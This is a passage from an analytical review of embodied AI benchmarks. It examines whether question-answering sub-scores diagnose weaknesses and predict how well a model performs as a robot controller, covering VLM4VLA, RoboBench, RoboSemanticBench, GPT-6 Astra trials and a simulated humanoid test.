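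The remaining planning tests fit poorly with the claim that task understanding is the stronger capability. GPT-4V succeeded on 28 per cent of the tasks designed to stress object understanding, 20 per cent of those stressing spatio-temporal perception, and 13 per cent of those stressing task understanding, though the tasks may also differ in difficulty in other respects. More strikingly, MiniCPM beat GPT-4V on operation knowledge and step sequence, yet none of its 270 plans was correct, and its output contained material that didn't belong in an answer. The sub-scores didn't reveal this problem because none of them requires a model to write a long plan in a fixed notation.

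### Whether the parts are separate

A sub-score can identify a specific weakness only if models can be weak in one part without being equally weak in the others. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy*, examined this by comparing whole benchmarks. They collected the scores of 51 models on 12 embodied and spatial tests, including ERQA, VSI-Bench and EmbSpatial-Bench, and ran 159 missing evaluations themselves. Model rankings were positively correlated between every pair of tests, with an average rank correlation of 0.487.

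A single statistical component accounted for 55.2 per cent of the variation in the scores. It correlated at 0.95 with the models' general ability, measured on nine benchmarks that are not specific to robotics. When Navasardyan and Davtyan removed general ability from the scores, the average correlation between the tests fell to 0.250. A low spatial score therefore often reflects only a weaker model. To find a spatial weakness, a team needs to compare the score with those of other models with similar general ability.

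The remaining correlations can come from format as well as from skill. RefSpatial-Bench and Where2Place have a rank correlation of 0.860, one of the highest in the study. Both test whether a model can point to a place in an image, but they are also the only two of the 12 tests that require coordinates. A model that hasn't learned to output coordinates will fail both, however well it understands the scene. The overlap also affects the overall ranking, in which 22 of the 51 models moved by at least three places when Navasardyan and Davtyan merged this pair and one other closely related pair.

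High correlations make diagnosis harder for a purely statistical reason. A diagnosis depends on the difference between two scores, and when the scores mostly rise and fall together, little is left in the difference except noise. Suppose two sub-scores have the same spread and the same reliability *ρ*, meaning the share of the variation between models that reflects real differences and not the particular questions asked. If their correlation is *r*, the reliability of the difference is

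(*ρ* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

If two sub-scores each have a reliability of 0.9 and their correlation is 0.487, the difference between them has a reliability of about 0.81, which is high enough to be useful. If their correlation is 0.86, the reliability of the difference drops to 0.29, so more than two-thirds of the apparent variation in models' strengths and weaknesses would be noise.

*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) scored nine models on five abilities within a single benchmark. After subtracting each model's average score, it found a correlation of 0.461 between knowledge and spatial ability and −0.757 between knowledge and perception. The paper suggests a trade-off in how models allocate their capacity, while cautioning that the sample is small. But the subtraction tends to produce negative correlations, because each model's five remainders must add up to zero and a high one must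 be offset by lower ones. If all five had the same spread, their average correlation would be exactly −0.25, regardless of the models' abilities. With nine models, neither reported correlation is clearly different from −0.25. The robotics audit avoids this problem by measuring general ability on separate tests.

Questions also tend to require several abilities. *GIM* (2026), a test of general reasoning, labels each question with its most prominent category but warns that most questions involve several. It recommends reading the category scores as different views of one underlying ability. Many embodied questions also combine abilities. For example, to say whether the food has been put away, a model has to recognise the food, find it and know what the task required.

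None of this rules out real specialisation. RoboBrain 2.5 leads in diagnosing execution mistakes on RoboBench but does much worse on planning mistakes, which is hard to explain by general ability. But a model can also do well on a whole task while failing at its supposed parts. In *Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026), models counted the boxes in a stack, including hidden ones needed to hold up the rest, and answered nine simpler questions about the same picture, such as how many layers or columns it has. Even the best models often got the total right and the simpler questions wrong, while people's answers fitted the expected hierarchy much better.

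The simpler skills may not limit the model in the way the designers assumed, because it could estimate the total from the overall look of the stack. Rim and colleagues asked each question separately, so their results show whether the answers are consistent but not how the model reached the total. They also found that training on the simpler steps, combined with rewards for correct totals, improved performance on both. They therefore treat their hierarchy as a tool for diagnosis and training, not as a proven set of prerequisites.

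### Tracing wrong answers to their causes

A model's explanation can sometimes show where it went wrong when its score can't. One ERQA-Plus question shows a robot facing the camera and asks which object is closest to the robot's left side. The answer is the cup, on the right of the picture. Qwen3-VL-32B correctly listed the objects from left to right, but then chose the can on the left of the picture, using the viewer's left instead of the robot's. A model that failed to detect the cup would have lost the same mark in the same category, but would need a different fix.

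Lin and colleagues did this systematically by having GPT-4o and two other models explain their answers, then examining 270 mistakes by hand, 30 for each model in each of three question categories. They sorted the mistakes into misunderstanding the instructions, misperceiving the frames, and reasoning wrongly from what the model had perceived. Perception errors dominated in questions about what was visible. Reasoning errors were a large part of the failures in questions about the agent's own position and its relation to objects. Across the whole benchmark, they estimate that reasoning errors make up over 60 per cent of all errors.

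On BEAR, by contrast, Qi and colleagues attributed most of GPT-4o's mistakes to perception. Both results can be right, because OST-Bench makes models combine views from different moments, while many BEAR questions only require pointing at things. The share of errors due to perception therefore depends partly on the test, and a team can't assume it will be the same for its own robot.

This method also assumes that the explanation accurately describes how the model reached its answer, which it may not. The boundary between the categories is unclear. In one example, a model remembered a television and its own change of position, then concluded that since the television was no longer in view, it must be behind the model. Lin and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, since the model could have used a table or chair to work out the direction. But the model may not have registered where they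 were, in which case the fault would lie at least partly in perception.

Their follow-up experiment needs less interpretation. It uses 200 questions about two objects that appear in different frames, such as which is further to the left. The model gets either only the frames needed for the answer or a long sequence that also includes many irrelevant ones. All three models were substantially less accurate with the long sequence, even though it contained the necessary frames, so finding the right frames is a separate bottleneck. Accuracy also dropped when the model had to link the objects through a chain of intermediate views. With both difficulties together, all three models answered only about 10 per cent of the questions correctly.

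### A design that separates ability from format

To tell the influence of an ability from that of a format, a benchmark has to ask about each fact in every format. For the freezer task, the questions could look like this:

| Ability | Yes/no | Four options | Own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object type | Is the marked object a pie? | Is it a pie, a plate, a candle or an apple? | What is the marked object? |
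| Temporal order | Did the robot open the freezer before it grasped the apple? | Which came first: opening the freezer, grasping the apple, grasping the pie or closing the freezer? | What did the robot do first? |
| Goal | Does the pie still need to go into the freezer? | What still needs to go in: the apple, the pie, both or neither? | What still needs to go in? |

The team would ask each version in a new conversation, so that the options in one don't give away the answer to another, and make "yes" and "no" correct equally often. It could then describe each chance-corrected score as

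score = overall level + effect of ability + effect of format + effect of the combination.

MFE-ETP tests most abilities in only one main format, so the effect of ability can't be separated from the effect of format. In the full grid, where each ability is tested in all three formats, the effect of an ability is its average score across formats, compared with the other abilities. If object type scores lowest in every format, the model is probably weak at recognising objects. If the ranking of abilities changes between formats, the combination of ability and format has a large effect, and the team should report scores by format instead of a single number for each ability.

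The number of facts matters more than the number of formats, because answers about the same fact aren't independent. To measure a 10-point difference between two abilities with a 95 per cent interval of about 10 points either way, a test needs roughly 190 independent facts for each ability when scores are near 50 per cent. Three abilities in three formats would then take about 1,700 answers, which takes little effort to mark automatically. People should also answer a sample, to check that the objects are recognisable in the pictures. Wrong answers can also help show what went wrong. In *Spatial-IQ*, most wrong options correspond to a specific mistake, such as merging two columns of boxes into one.

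The grid would show which abilities are weak, but not which weakness makes the plans fail. To find that out, the team would need to repeat Zhang and colleagues' experiment with every combination of object facts, spatio-temporal facts and task knowledge. There are eight combinations, including none, so 50 tasks would produce 400 plans. Another 50 plans, with true but irrelevant facts of similar length in the prompt, would check whether extra text alone changes the success rate. The added facts should be limited to what a person can see in the image, and facts about things out of view should be tested in a separate condition. An improvement from the visible facts would point to a failure to perceive or use what was in the picture, while an improvement from the others would mean that the robot needed to look around.

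## Whether scores predict a trained robot controller

A team that wants to build a vision-language-action model (VLA) has to pick a base model before it has a controller to test. Training a controller from every candidate is expensive, so the team may choose by question-answering scores instead. This works only if the models that answer best also make the best controllers.

### How a vision-language model becomes a controller

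Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, tested this with a deliberately simple conversion that works the same way for every base model. (They are a different team from the one behind MFE-ETP.) It has four steps:

1. The model's vision encoder, the part that processes images, turns one camera image into a series of vectors. The instruction, such as "pick up cube", follows as text.
2. The team adds one extra input at the end, called an action query. It has no meaning at first, and training adjusts its values.
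3. The model processes the whole sequence as it would process a question. Instead of having it produce a word, the team takes the vector that the model has computed at the position of the action query.
4. A small network turns that vector into the next four or ten movements. Each movement is seven numbers, which describe how the gripper should move and turn and whether it should be open or closed.

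The training data are recorded demonstrations. At each recorded moment, the controller gets a penalty for differing from the demonstration:

penalty = (error in the movement)² + penalty for the wrong gripper state,

with the square softened for large errors. Training then changes every weight in the model to reduce this penalty. The new parts make up less than 1 per cent of the total, so the controller inherits nearly all its weights from the model that took the question-answering test.

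This is the main reason to expect scores to predict the controller's performance. A model that can't tell a pie from a plate will probably do badly at both answering questions and controlling a robot. But the penalty depends only on how well the model imitates the demonstrations, not on whether it keeps its old skills. Answering in words also requires less precision than moving a robot. A model can correctly answer that the cup is left of the plate while misjudging the cup's position by ten centimetres, but a gripper with the same error would miss the cup.

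Many VLAs use more elaborate networks that generate each movement from random noise. Zhang and colleagues avoided these because their results vary too much. When they repeatedly ran π0, one such VLA, from the same starting position, its success rate fluctuated by up to 20 points. The simple version doesn't seem to lose much performance. On one of their tests, π0 and the simple controller built on the same base model both completed an average of 3.51 tasks out of five.

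### Nine base models in three simulators

The team converted nine models. Six were from Alibaba's Qwen family of general-purpose models. Two were versions of PaliGemma, which Google designed for further training, and one was KosMos-2, a Microsoft model that specialises in linking words to regions of an image.

In Calvin, the controller trains in three simulated scenes and is tested in a fourth with different colours. It attempts 1,000 sequences of five tasks, and the score is the average number of tasks it completes per sequence. For SimplerEnv, the controller trains on recordings of a real robot but is tested in simulation, with 24 trials of each of four tasks. The Libero test has ten long tasks with 50 trials each.

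| Base model | Parameters (billions) | Calvin (tasks out of 5) | SimplerEnv (%) | Libero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.8 | 3.86 | 48.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.3 | 4.06 | 46.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.4 | 3.94 | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 44.8 | 46.8 |
| PaliGemma-1 | 2.9 | 3.51 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
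| PaliGemma-2 | 3.0 | 3.41 | 57.3 | 46.2 |
| KosMos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60.4 | 55.0 |

What the models learned before training on robot data clearly matters. When the team started three of them from random weights, Calvin scores fell to between 1.1 and 1.8 tasks and SimplerEnv scores to between 14 and 18 per cent. But models that answered questions better did not consistently control robots better. The correlation between a model's general score and its control result was 0.839 on Calvin, −0.358 on SimplerEnv and −0.194 on Libero. KosMos-2, the smallest model, came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv. Zhang and colleagues write that it also had the highest score on Libero, but their table shows Qwen3-VL-2B slightly ahead.

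They conclude that general ability is a poor predictor of control. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because of how they measured general ability. For the Qwen models, they averaged published scores on 18 benchmarks, of which only a few, such as ERQA and VSI-Bench, are embodied or spatial. The other two families lacked most of these scores, so they used four benchmarks for PaliGemma and one for KosMos-2, then lowered the results by an amount the paper doesn't give.

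This adjustment affects all three correlations. The three marked-down models did worst on Calvin, so lowering their general scores strengthens the positive correlation there. They did well on SimplerEnv, averaging 57.7 per cent against 50.5 for the Qwen models, so the adjustment shifts the correlation there in the negative direction.

Nine models are also too few to rule out a useful relationship. The 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from about −0.83 to 0.40 on SimplerEnv and from −0.76 to 0.54 on Libero, so the true correlation on Libero could be moderately positive. A study would need about 29 models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5.

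The ranking on SimplerEnv is also fragile. KosMos-2 succeeded in 58 of 96 trials and Qwen3-VL-8B in 56. KosMos-2's lead comes from stacking cubes, where it succeeded in 7 of 24 attempts, while the other eight models combined succeeded once in 192. On the other three tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B was ahead by 56 successes to 51. A team choosing by general scores could therefore have missed the only model that learned to stack, though the result doesn't show that KosMos-2 is generally the better base.

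### Training a model on embodied questions first

The second experiment in *VLM4VLA* is closer to what developers of embodied models do. *VLM4VLA* trained Qwen2.5-VL on additional spatial and robotics data, then converted each resulting model into a controller. In one case it used an existing model, RoboBrain 2.0, which has the same base. It tested these controllers only on Calvin.

| Extra training | Base model | Reported gain on questions | Change on Calvin (tasks) |
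|---|---|---|---|
| RoboPoint: pointing at places | 3B | about 20% | −0.073 |
| ViCA-332K: sizes, positions, distances | 3B | about 15% on VSI-Bench | −0.009 |
| BridgeVQA: spatial questions on robot images | 3B | none given | −0.091 |
| Robo2VLM: questions from robot recordings | 3B | about 60% | −0.096 |
| RoboBrain 2.0: pointing, planning, paths | 7B | none given | −0.170 |
| Generating images and depth maps | 7B | none given | −0.181 |
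| Mixture of embodied and general questions | 7B | none given | −0.079 |

Robo2VLM's 667,000 questions come from 176,000 real robot recordings, and one printed example is about which direction the robot will move next. Training a model on these questions raised its score on Robo2VLM's own test by about 60 per cent, but a robot controller built on the trained model did slightly worse than one built on the same model without that training.

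All seven changes are negative, but this isn't strong evidence that such training does harm. With 1,000 sequences, the difference between two controllers is uncertain by about 0.15 tasks in either direction, and only two of the losses are larger than that. Each group also shares one baseline, so a baseline that scored high by chance would make every change in its group look worse. It is safer to conclude only that better answers didn't bring better control on Calvin. That failure is still notable because Calvin is the simulator where general scores and control were correlated.

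One possible explanation is that part of the gain from ViCA-332K or Robo2VLM came from learning which answers are common, which wouldn't help a controller. Brown and colleagues found the same risk with VSI-Bench. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this by running their retrained models without images, so it remains a guess.

### The vision encoder as an explanation

Zhang and colleagues propose a different explanation: describing a scene and acting in it require different visual information. To test this, they kept parts of the model fixed while training the rest to control the robot.

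| Base model | Calvin, all parts trained | Calvin, vision encoder fixed | SimplerEnv, all parts trained | SimplerEnv, vision encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.86 | 2.86 | 48.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.06 | 2.82 | 46.8 | 25.5 |
| PaliGemma-1 | 3.51 | 0.50 | 55.3 | 13.3 |

Freezing the vision encoder during training lowered scores by between one and three tasks on Calvin and by at least 21 points on SimplerEnv. With its vision encoder frozen, PaliGemma-1 did worse on Calvin than the same model trained from random weights, which completed 1.13 tasks. By contrast, freezing the word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words, made little difference. The team takes this to mean that vision is the bottleneck, not language. But word embeddings are only the input layer of the language part of the model, and the experiment didn't freeze the much larger network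 that follows.

To test whether the encoder only needed to get used to simulated pictures, the team added a training stage before converting Qwen3-VL-4B into a robot controller. In this stage, the model learned to predict a robot's movements from real images, with the movements written as answers to questions. When the encoder stayed fixed during both stages, the controller scored 28.0 per cent on SimplerEnv, about the same as the 27.6 per cent it scored without the extra stage. When the encoder could change during the extra stage and was then fixed, the score rose to 45.7 per cent. The extra stage used real images in both cases, so the gain came from adapting the encoder to movement rather than to simulated pictures.

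The extra stage has little practical benefit for someone building a controller. When the encoder could also change during controller training, as it normally would, the stage raised the score only from 56.3 to 59.4, a difference of three trials out of 96. It also used the same collection of robot recordings as controller training. The experiment therefore shows that the encoder has to learn from movement at some point, but gives little reason to do this early.

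It also suggests why a question-answering score can fail to predict a controller's success. The score measures what a model can put into words with its original encoder, but the controller's success depends on how well that encoder adapts during training, which questions about a finished recording don't test.

### Eight models and RoboBench's separate abilities

A single general score may hide a relationship that a more specific one would reveal. Luo and colleagues looked for one by comparing eight models' RoboBench scores with their results as controllers on Calvin and Libero, under the VLM4VLA conversion. Their correlations are as follows:

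| RoboBench score | Calvin | Libero |
|---|---|---|
| Robot type and camera view | 0.625 | −0.068 |
| Objects | 0.884 | 0.011 |
| Scenes: space, time, causes | 0.833 | 0.064 |
| Where to touch and how to move | 0.053 | 0.677 |
| Where the robot should stand | 0.075 | −0.680 |
| Diagnosing execution mistakes | −0.057 | −0.259 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that perception helps on Calvin, while understanding affordances helps on Libero. They suggest that Calvin's unfamiliar scene makes it important to recognise objects reliably over a series of tasks, whereas Libero has a fixed table and more varied handling of objects.

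With eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Only the correlations for the object and scene scores on Calvin do. But Luo and colleagues calculated twelve correlations, and if these were independent and no real relationship existed, at least one would pass by chance about 46 per cent of the time. The object score still passes after the simplest correction, which divides the 5 per cent by twelve, but the scene score doesn't.

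Even the object scores are of little help in choosing between good models. The two PaliGemma models scored 17 and 18 on objects and completed about 3.5 tasks on Calvin, while the six Qwen models scored between 41 and 52 on objects and completed about 4 tasks. Among the Qwen models alone, the correlation with Calvin is about −0.2 for object scores and close to zero for scene scores. The analysis therefore mostly compares two model families, and any other difference between them, such as how well each follows an answer format, would produce a similar correlation.

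The affordance result on Libero doesn't have this problem, and it doesn't depend on Qwen3-VL-2B, the one model that did unusually well there. Without that model, the correlation is still about 0.71, although with seven models it would need to reach 0.75 to be statistically significant. But all eight models scored between 17 and 28 per cent on these affordance questions, and GPT-5.4 scored about 26 per cent without seeing any images, so differences between models at that level may have little to do with understanding handles and lids.

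The score for where the robot should stand gives a reason to be cautious about these correlations. It correlates with Libero as strongly as the affordance score does, but negatively, and knowing where to stand is unlikely to make a robot worse at working on a table. Without Qwen3-VL-2B, the correlation shrinks to about −0.2.

Both studies found that question-answering scores separate strong families from weak ones on Calvin, and neither found a statistically reliable link on Libero. But the Calvin and Libero results in RoboBench match those in VLM4VLA after rounding, so both analyses appear to rest on the same controllers and don't confirm each other independently. Luo and colleagues' comparison also leaves out KosMos-2 and SimplerEnv, the model and simulator that produced VLM4VLA's most surprising result. Both studies took place entirely in simulation, which Zhang and colleagues chose so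 that others could repeat their tests.

### Cases in which embodied training helped

Other teams have reported that embodied training does produce a better controller. The cleanest comparison in *Embodied-R1.5* is between the model of that name and Qwen3-VL-8B, which it was built from. The developers attached the same movement-generating network to each model and trained both on Libero's tasks. After 10,000 steps, the controller based on Embodied-R1.5 succeeded in 92 per cent of trials and the other in 82 per cent. After 80,000 steps, the success rates were 97 and 96 per cent. The advantage also appeared with a second type of movement network.

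So the embodied training mostly made the controller faster to train. This helps a team with little robot data, but the final difference of one point is hard to distinguish from chance, and there was little room for a larger one. The VLM4VLA experiment showed no such speedup, and its retrained models tended to do slightly worse across checkpoints from 10,000 to 30,000 steps.

Question-answering scores would have been an unreliable guide even here. Embodied-R1.5 scored higher than its starting model by about 14 points on pointing, 11 on planning and 3 on cognition and spatial reasoning, but it scored lower on OpenEQA, 62.6 against 65.1. A team that chose its base model by OpenEQA score would have picked the starting model, which learned more slowly.

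The strongest positive result comes from physical robots. In *RynnBrain 1.1*, the researchers gave RynnBrain and a general Qwen model the same controller training and tested both on three long tasks. The RynnBrain controller completed 86.7 per cent of attempts and the Qwen controller 60.0 per cent. On a task that involved grabbing spatulas, the scores were 95 and 50 per cent. If each task had 20 trials, the fewest that could produce a score of 95 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall difference would run from about 12 to 42 points. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the trials, though it could partly reflect one lucky training run.

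Both findings come from the embodied model's own developers, and each compares only two base models. They show that some packages of embodied training help, but not that the model with the higher benchmark score will make the better robot controller. Both packages taught the model to give coordinates and draw paths as well as answer questions. Those skills can't fully explain the gains, because RoboBrain 2.0 also learned to point and trace paths and still did worse than its base on Calvin. The choice of test may matter as much, since neither positive result involved Calvin.

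*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) gives a better idea of which content helps. The researchers trained a controller to write a short text before each movement and varied what the text described. Without any text, the controller succeeded in 19.0 per cent of trials on VLABench, a simulated test that requires some common sense.

| What the controller learned to write | Change in success (points) |
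|---|---|
| The goal | −1.2 |
| The bounding box of each object | −1.4 |
| The next movement, in words | +4.1 |
| The path of the gripper, as points in the image | +4.8 |
| Sub-task, movement and path together | +7.4 |
| Everything | +8.2 |

Descriptions of the goal or of where objects are, which resemble much of what embodied benchmarks test, didn't help by themselves. Descriptions of the movement did, and adding the other descriptions to them seemed to help further. The finished controller, ERVLA, doesn't need to write descriptions while it works, but removing them from its training lowered its VLABench score from 53.2 to 40.9 per cent, so the benefit came from what the model learned while writing them.

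The same researchers compared nine base models, six of which VLM4VLA had also tested. Without the written descriptions, a model's general strength was only weakly related to its success as a controller. With them, stronger models did better more consistently, although Qwen3-VL-4B beat the larger Qwen3-VL-8B on several tests. A correlation between benchmark scores and control under one training method may therefore not hold under another.

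Questions about movement can also help a model that never becomes a VLA. *Robot-R1* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) turned robot demonstrations into about 7,500 multiple-choice questions on where the gripper is, where it should go next and which way it has to move. It used them to train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several lines of reasoning and training strengthens those that end in the right answer. The model improved by 31 per cent on the manipulation tasks of EmbodiedBench, where it chooses the robot's actions itself. Ordinary training on worked answers brought limited gains and often made the model worse at unfamiliar tasks. The training method therefore seems to matter as well as the subject of the questions, and this could be another reason the question sets in VLM4VLA didn't help.

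### Whether the controller uses what its base model knows

A model may keep its knowledge through controller training but fail to use it when acting. *RoboSemanticBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by turning quiz questions into a grasping task. The robot gets a question, such as a two-digit addition, with four or ten possible answers, each assigned to a lettered block. It must pick up the block with the right answer and put it in a marked zone. The movement is always much the same, so the difficulty is in choosing the block.

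The team trained nine controllers on demonstrations and ran 500 episodes for each of six question sets. Three sets had four options and three had ten, so a robot that grasped a random block every time would pick the correct one in 17.5 per cent of episodes. π0 grasped a block in 98.4 per cent of episodes and the correct one in 12.7 per cent. The best controller, π0.5, grasped a block in 99.7 per cent and the correct one in 21.8 per cent.

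Yu and colleagues separate choosing from grasping by counting only the episodes in which the robot grasped a block. They correct the share of right choices for guessing, so random choice gives 0 and perfect choice gives 1. Each of the nine controllers averaged between −0.19 and 0.05. Replacing the blocks with everyday objects such as toy cars and shoes made almost no difference for the two controllers the team retested.

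The negative scores are odd because a controller that ignored the question should be right about as often as chance, provided the blocks and letters are placed at random. One controller grasped a block in 96.8 per cent of the ten-option general-knowledge episodes but chose correctly in only 0.6 per cent. Guessing would have been right in about 10 per cent, so the test may have an unnoticed pattern that misleads the controllers.

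Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary visual questions into the controller's training, to preserve the base model's knowledge, lowered the average success rate from 10.7 to 8.2 per cent. Having the model write out its reasoning before it moved raised the rate to 16.0 per cent, still slightly below the random figure. They also examined the arithmetic episodes in which this reasoning controller grasped a block but failed. In about 90 per cent of them, the written reasoning had identified the right answer, which a question-answering test would have marked correct, but the arm had gone to a different block.

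Few household tasks require arithmetic, so this failure may not be as large with ordinary instructions. But a milder version occurred in ERVLA's trials on physical robots. When the instruction named the object in an uncluttered scene, ERVLA succeeded in 96 per cent of trials and π0.5 in 97. When the instruction was indirect, such as "put away the object that is not a fruit", those rates fell to 42 and 31 per cent. With five trials per task, the gap between the two controllers could be due to chance, but the drop for both is much too large to be explained that way.

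A separate planner might avoid this problem. It could identify the toy car as the object that isn't a fruit and pass on the instruction "pick up the toy car", a kind of command the controller already follows well.

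## What happens when models plan and act

GPT-4V and MiniCPM had almost equal question-answering totals on MFE-ETP in 2024. But when Zhang and colleagues gave them planning tasks, GPT-4V got 19 of the 100 general ones right and MiniCPM got none. MiniCPM also failed all 170 of the more specific ones.

A model with GPT-4V's success rate would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing all 100 general tasks, so luck can't explain MiniCPM's result. Output format might explain it, because MiniCPM added stray text to plans that were supposed to be in a fixed notation. A person marking a plan can ignore such text, but a strict marker could have rejected a sensible plan because a robot's software couldn't run it. Zhang and colleagues got the same result on MiniCPM's official demonstration website, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. However, MiniCPM may still have worked out the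 right steps for the pie task but failed to write them in the required notation.

The length of the plans is another possible cause. Suppose a plan has eleven steps, like the one for the freezer, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 86 per cent of the time writes a perfect plan 19 per cent of the time. A model that gets each step right 65 per cent of the time does so less than 1 per cent of the time. A moderate difference in reliability, which an average of eight sub-scores could easily hide, might therefore produce most of the gap even if the models had no difficulty with the notation.

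Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by converting MiniCPM's replies into the permitted actions by hand and scoring the result. Whatever the cause, a team choosing between the two models by their total scores would not have known that one of them couldn't do the job. This single pair of models, both long out of date, shows that equal totals can hide a large difference in planning, but not how often this happens.

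### Question-answering scores of newer models

Google announced Gemini Robotics ER 2 on 30 July 2026 and reports that it scores highest on ERQA and on detecting whether a task has succeeded. The model card (Google DeepMind, 2026) refers readers to the charts in that announcement for the results.

First place on ERQA is hard to interpret because laboratories get such different scores for the same model. LLM Stats, a website that collects developers' figures, lists OpenAI's GPT-5 at 65.7 per cent, about 26 more correct answers than BAAI FlagEval counted. By comparison, only 3.5 points separate three models' average scores across 15 embodied benchmarks on Google DeepMind's 2025 *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* page: 62.8 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, 60.6 for GPT-5 and 59.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

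Some of the results OpenAI and Anthropic publicised this autumn are about acting instead. According to Yang, Goh and colleagues in *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 per cent on RoboDojo, a simulated test with two-armed robots. OpenAI's developer account reposted GPT-6.2 Astra's results on physical robots, as described in 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026).

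In tests like these, the multimodal model has a third role, distinct from those of the planner and the VLA. It receives camera images and outputs a command, such as a new position for the gripper, and ordinary control software moves the joints. The model gets no training on robot data first, so the same model answers questions and acts, and a failure to act can't be due to changes made during controller training.

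### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

The largest study of this kind is *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), which a joint research team published in October. It covers 12 simulated tests with robot arms, dexterous hands, humanoids, household chores and navigation. The protocol has three stages:

1. For each task, GPT-6 Astra studies the benchmark's training demonstrations and writes a package of notes for itself. This typically includes instructions, sample movements, pictures, small Python programs and ways to recover from mistakes. The team then freezes the package.
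2. Each test episode starts in a new session with that package. The model looks at the scene, chooses one or more actions, sees what happened and chooses again.
3. If the benchmark's usual step limit runs out, the episode continues from where it is, up to ten times the limit. Nobody resets the scene, so earlier mistakes remain.

RoboLab, one of the 12 tests, had no demonstrations to study. The team did not extend the standard limit for BEHAVIOR, another of the tests, because it was already long.

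With the extra steps, the model succeeded in more than 95 per cent of episodes on the LIBERO tests and on SIMPLE, a test for humanoid robots, and in around 90 per cent on DexJoCo, which uses dexterous hands. On RoboDojo, they roughly tripled its success rate, to 81.9 per cent. They helped much less on LHPR-VLN, a test of long navigation tasks, where the model sometimes got stuck on the way to an intermediate destination, lost track of its plan and wandered.

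These results took a lot of computing. On one LIBERO test where the model succeeded more than 97 per cent of the time, each episode took nearly an hour and used about a million tokens, the small units of text and image data that models process. The team estimates the cost at one dollar per million tokens. Longer LIBERO tasks took nearly two hours and cost about nine dollars each, and a RoboDojo episode with the extended limit took more than three hours on average.

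The team also tried combining GPT-6 Astra with π0.5, a VLA that had been through further training on RoboDojo.

| Arrangement | Success on RoboDojo (%) |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra sets sub-goals and π0.5 carries them out | 5.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone, without demonstrations | 15.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra reviews π0.5's movements, four at a time | 25.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone, with demonstrations | 29.7 |
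| GPT-6 Astra reviews π0.5's movements, with demonstrations | 54.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone, with demonstrations and up to ten times the steps | 81.9 |

A planner that only passed instructions to the VLA did no better than the VLA alone. Combining the two helped only when GPT-6 Astra could change or reject each movement before the robot made it. This is evidence against the simplest version of the separate planner, in which understanding the task well is enough because another model handles the movement. The result may be partly due to this VLA, however. If π0.5 was trained mainly on instructions for whole tasks, it may have followed instructions for smaller steps badly.

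### The same model on physical robots

The team then connected GPT-6 Astra to eight robot configurations, from single arms to a humanoid. This time the model got no demonstrations, only information written by a person, such as joint limits and camera positions. Trials normally lasted up to an hour, and a person judged the outcome.

| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
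| Folding cloth, on one robot | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching, on one robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug, on three robots | 0 of 11 |

The samples are small, so the 95 per cent intervals are wide, running from 0 to 26 per cent for the plug and from 74 to 99 per cent for rigid objects. The intervals are still far apart, so the difference between the tasks is real. Questions about a recording probably could not have predicted it, because a model that can describe exactly how a plug fits into a socket may still be a few millimetres off, with no sense of touch to correct the error.

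Hardware problems often prevented the extra attempts that had helped so much in simulation. Two of the three plug trials on one arm ended when a joint collision triggered a fault. A wheeled robot overheated in both attempts to collect flowers. The finger joints of a dexterous hand stalled under load during repeated grasps, and the hand reached 62 °C.

Even so, physical robots are improving quickly. 量子位 reports results from Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF. It has 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, with 30 trials of each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 per cent of trials, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 per cent. If both models did all 480 trials, the 95 per cent interval for the improvement is about 16 to 27 percentage points. This is much firmer evidence than a handful of attempts at folding cloth. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope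 and to spread out a T-shirt, which other models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

### Ten tasks for a simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026) introduced AA-Robotics-Sim, in which a model controls a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model gets five practice episodes for each of ten tasks and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then tries the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, and earns partial credit for partial progress.

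| Model | Score (out of 100) | Full successes in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

Second and third place differ by two full successes, which is effectively a tie. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead is more convincing, but the 100 episodes aren't independent. All ten scenes of a task start from a copy of the same notes, so one bad practice session could spoil ten results.

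The tasks give a better idea of what these models can do. Every model walked to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package, and GPT-6.2 Astra set the right sum on an abacus in all ten scenes. In RoboSemanticBench, by contrast, a vision-language-action model often worked out the right answer and then picked up the wrong block. A general model that controls the robot directly doesn't seem to have that problem, at least on the abacus.

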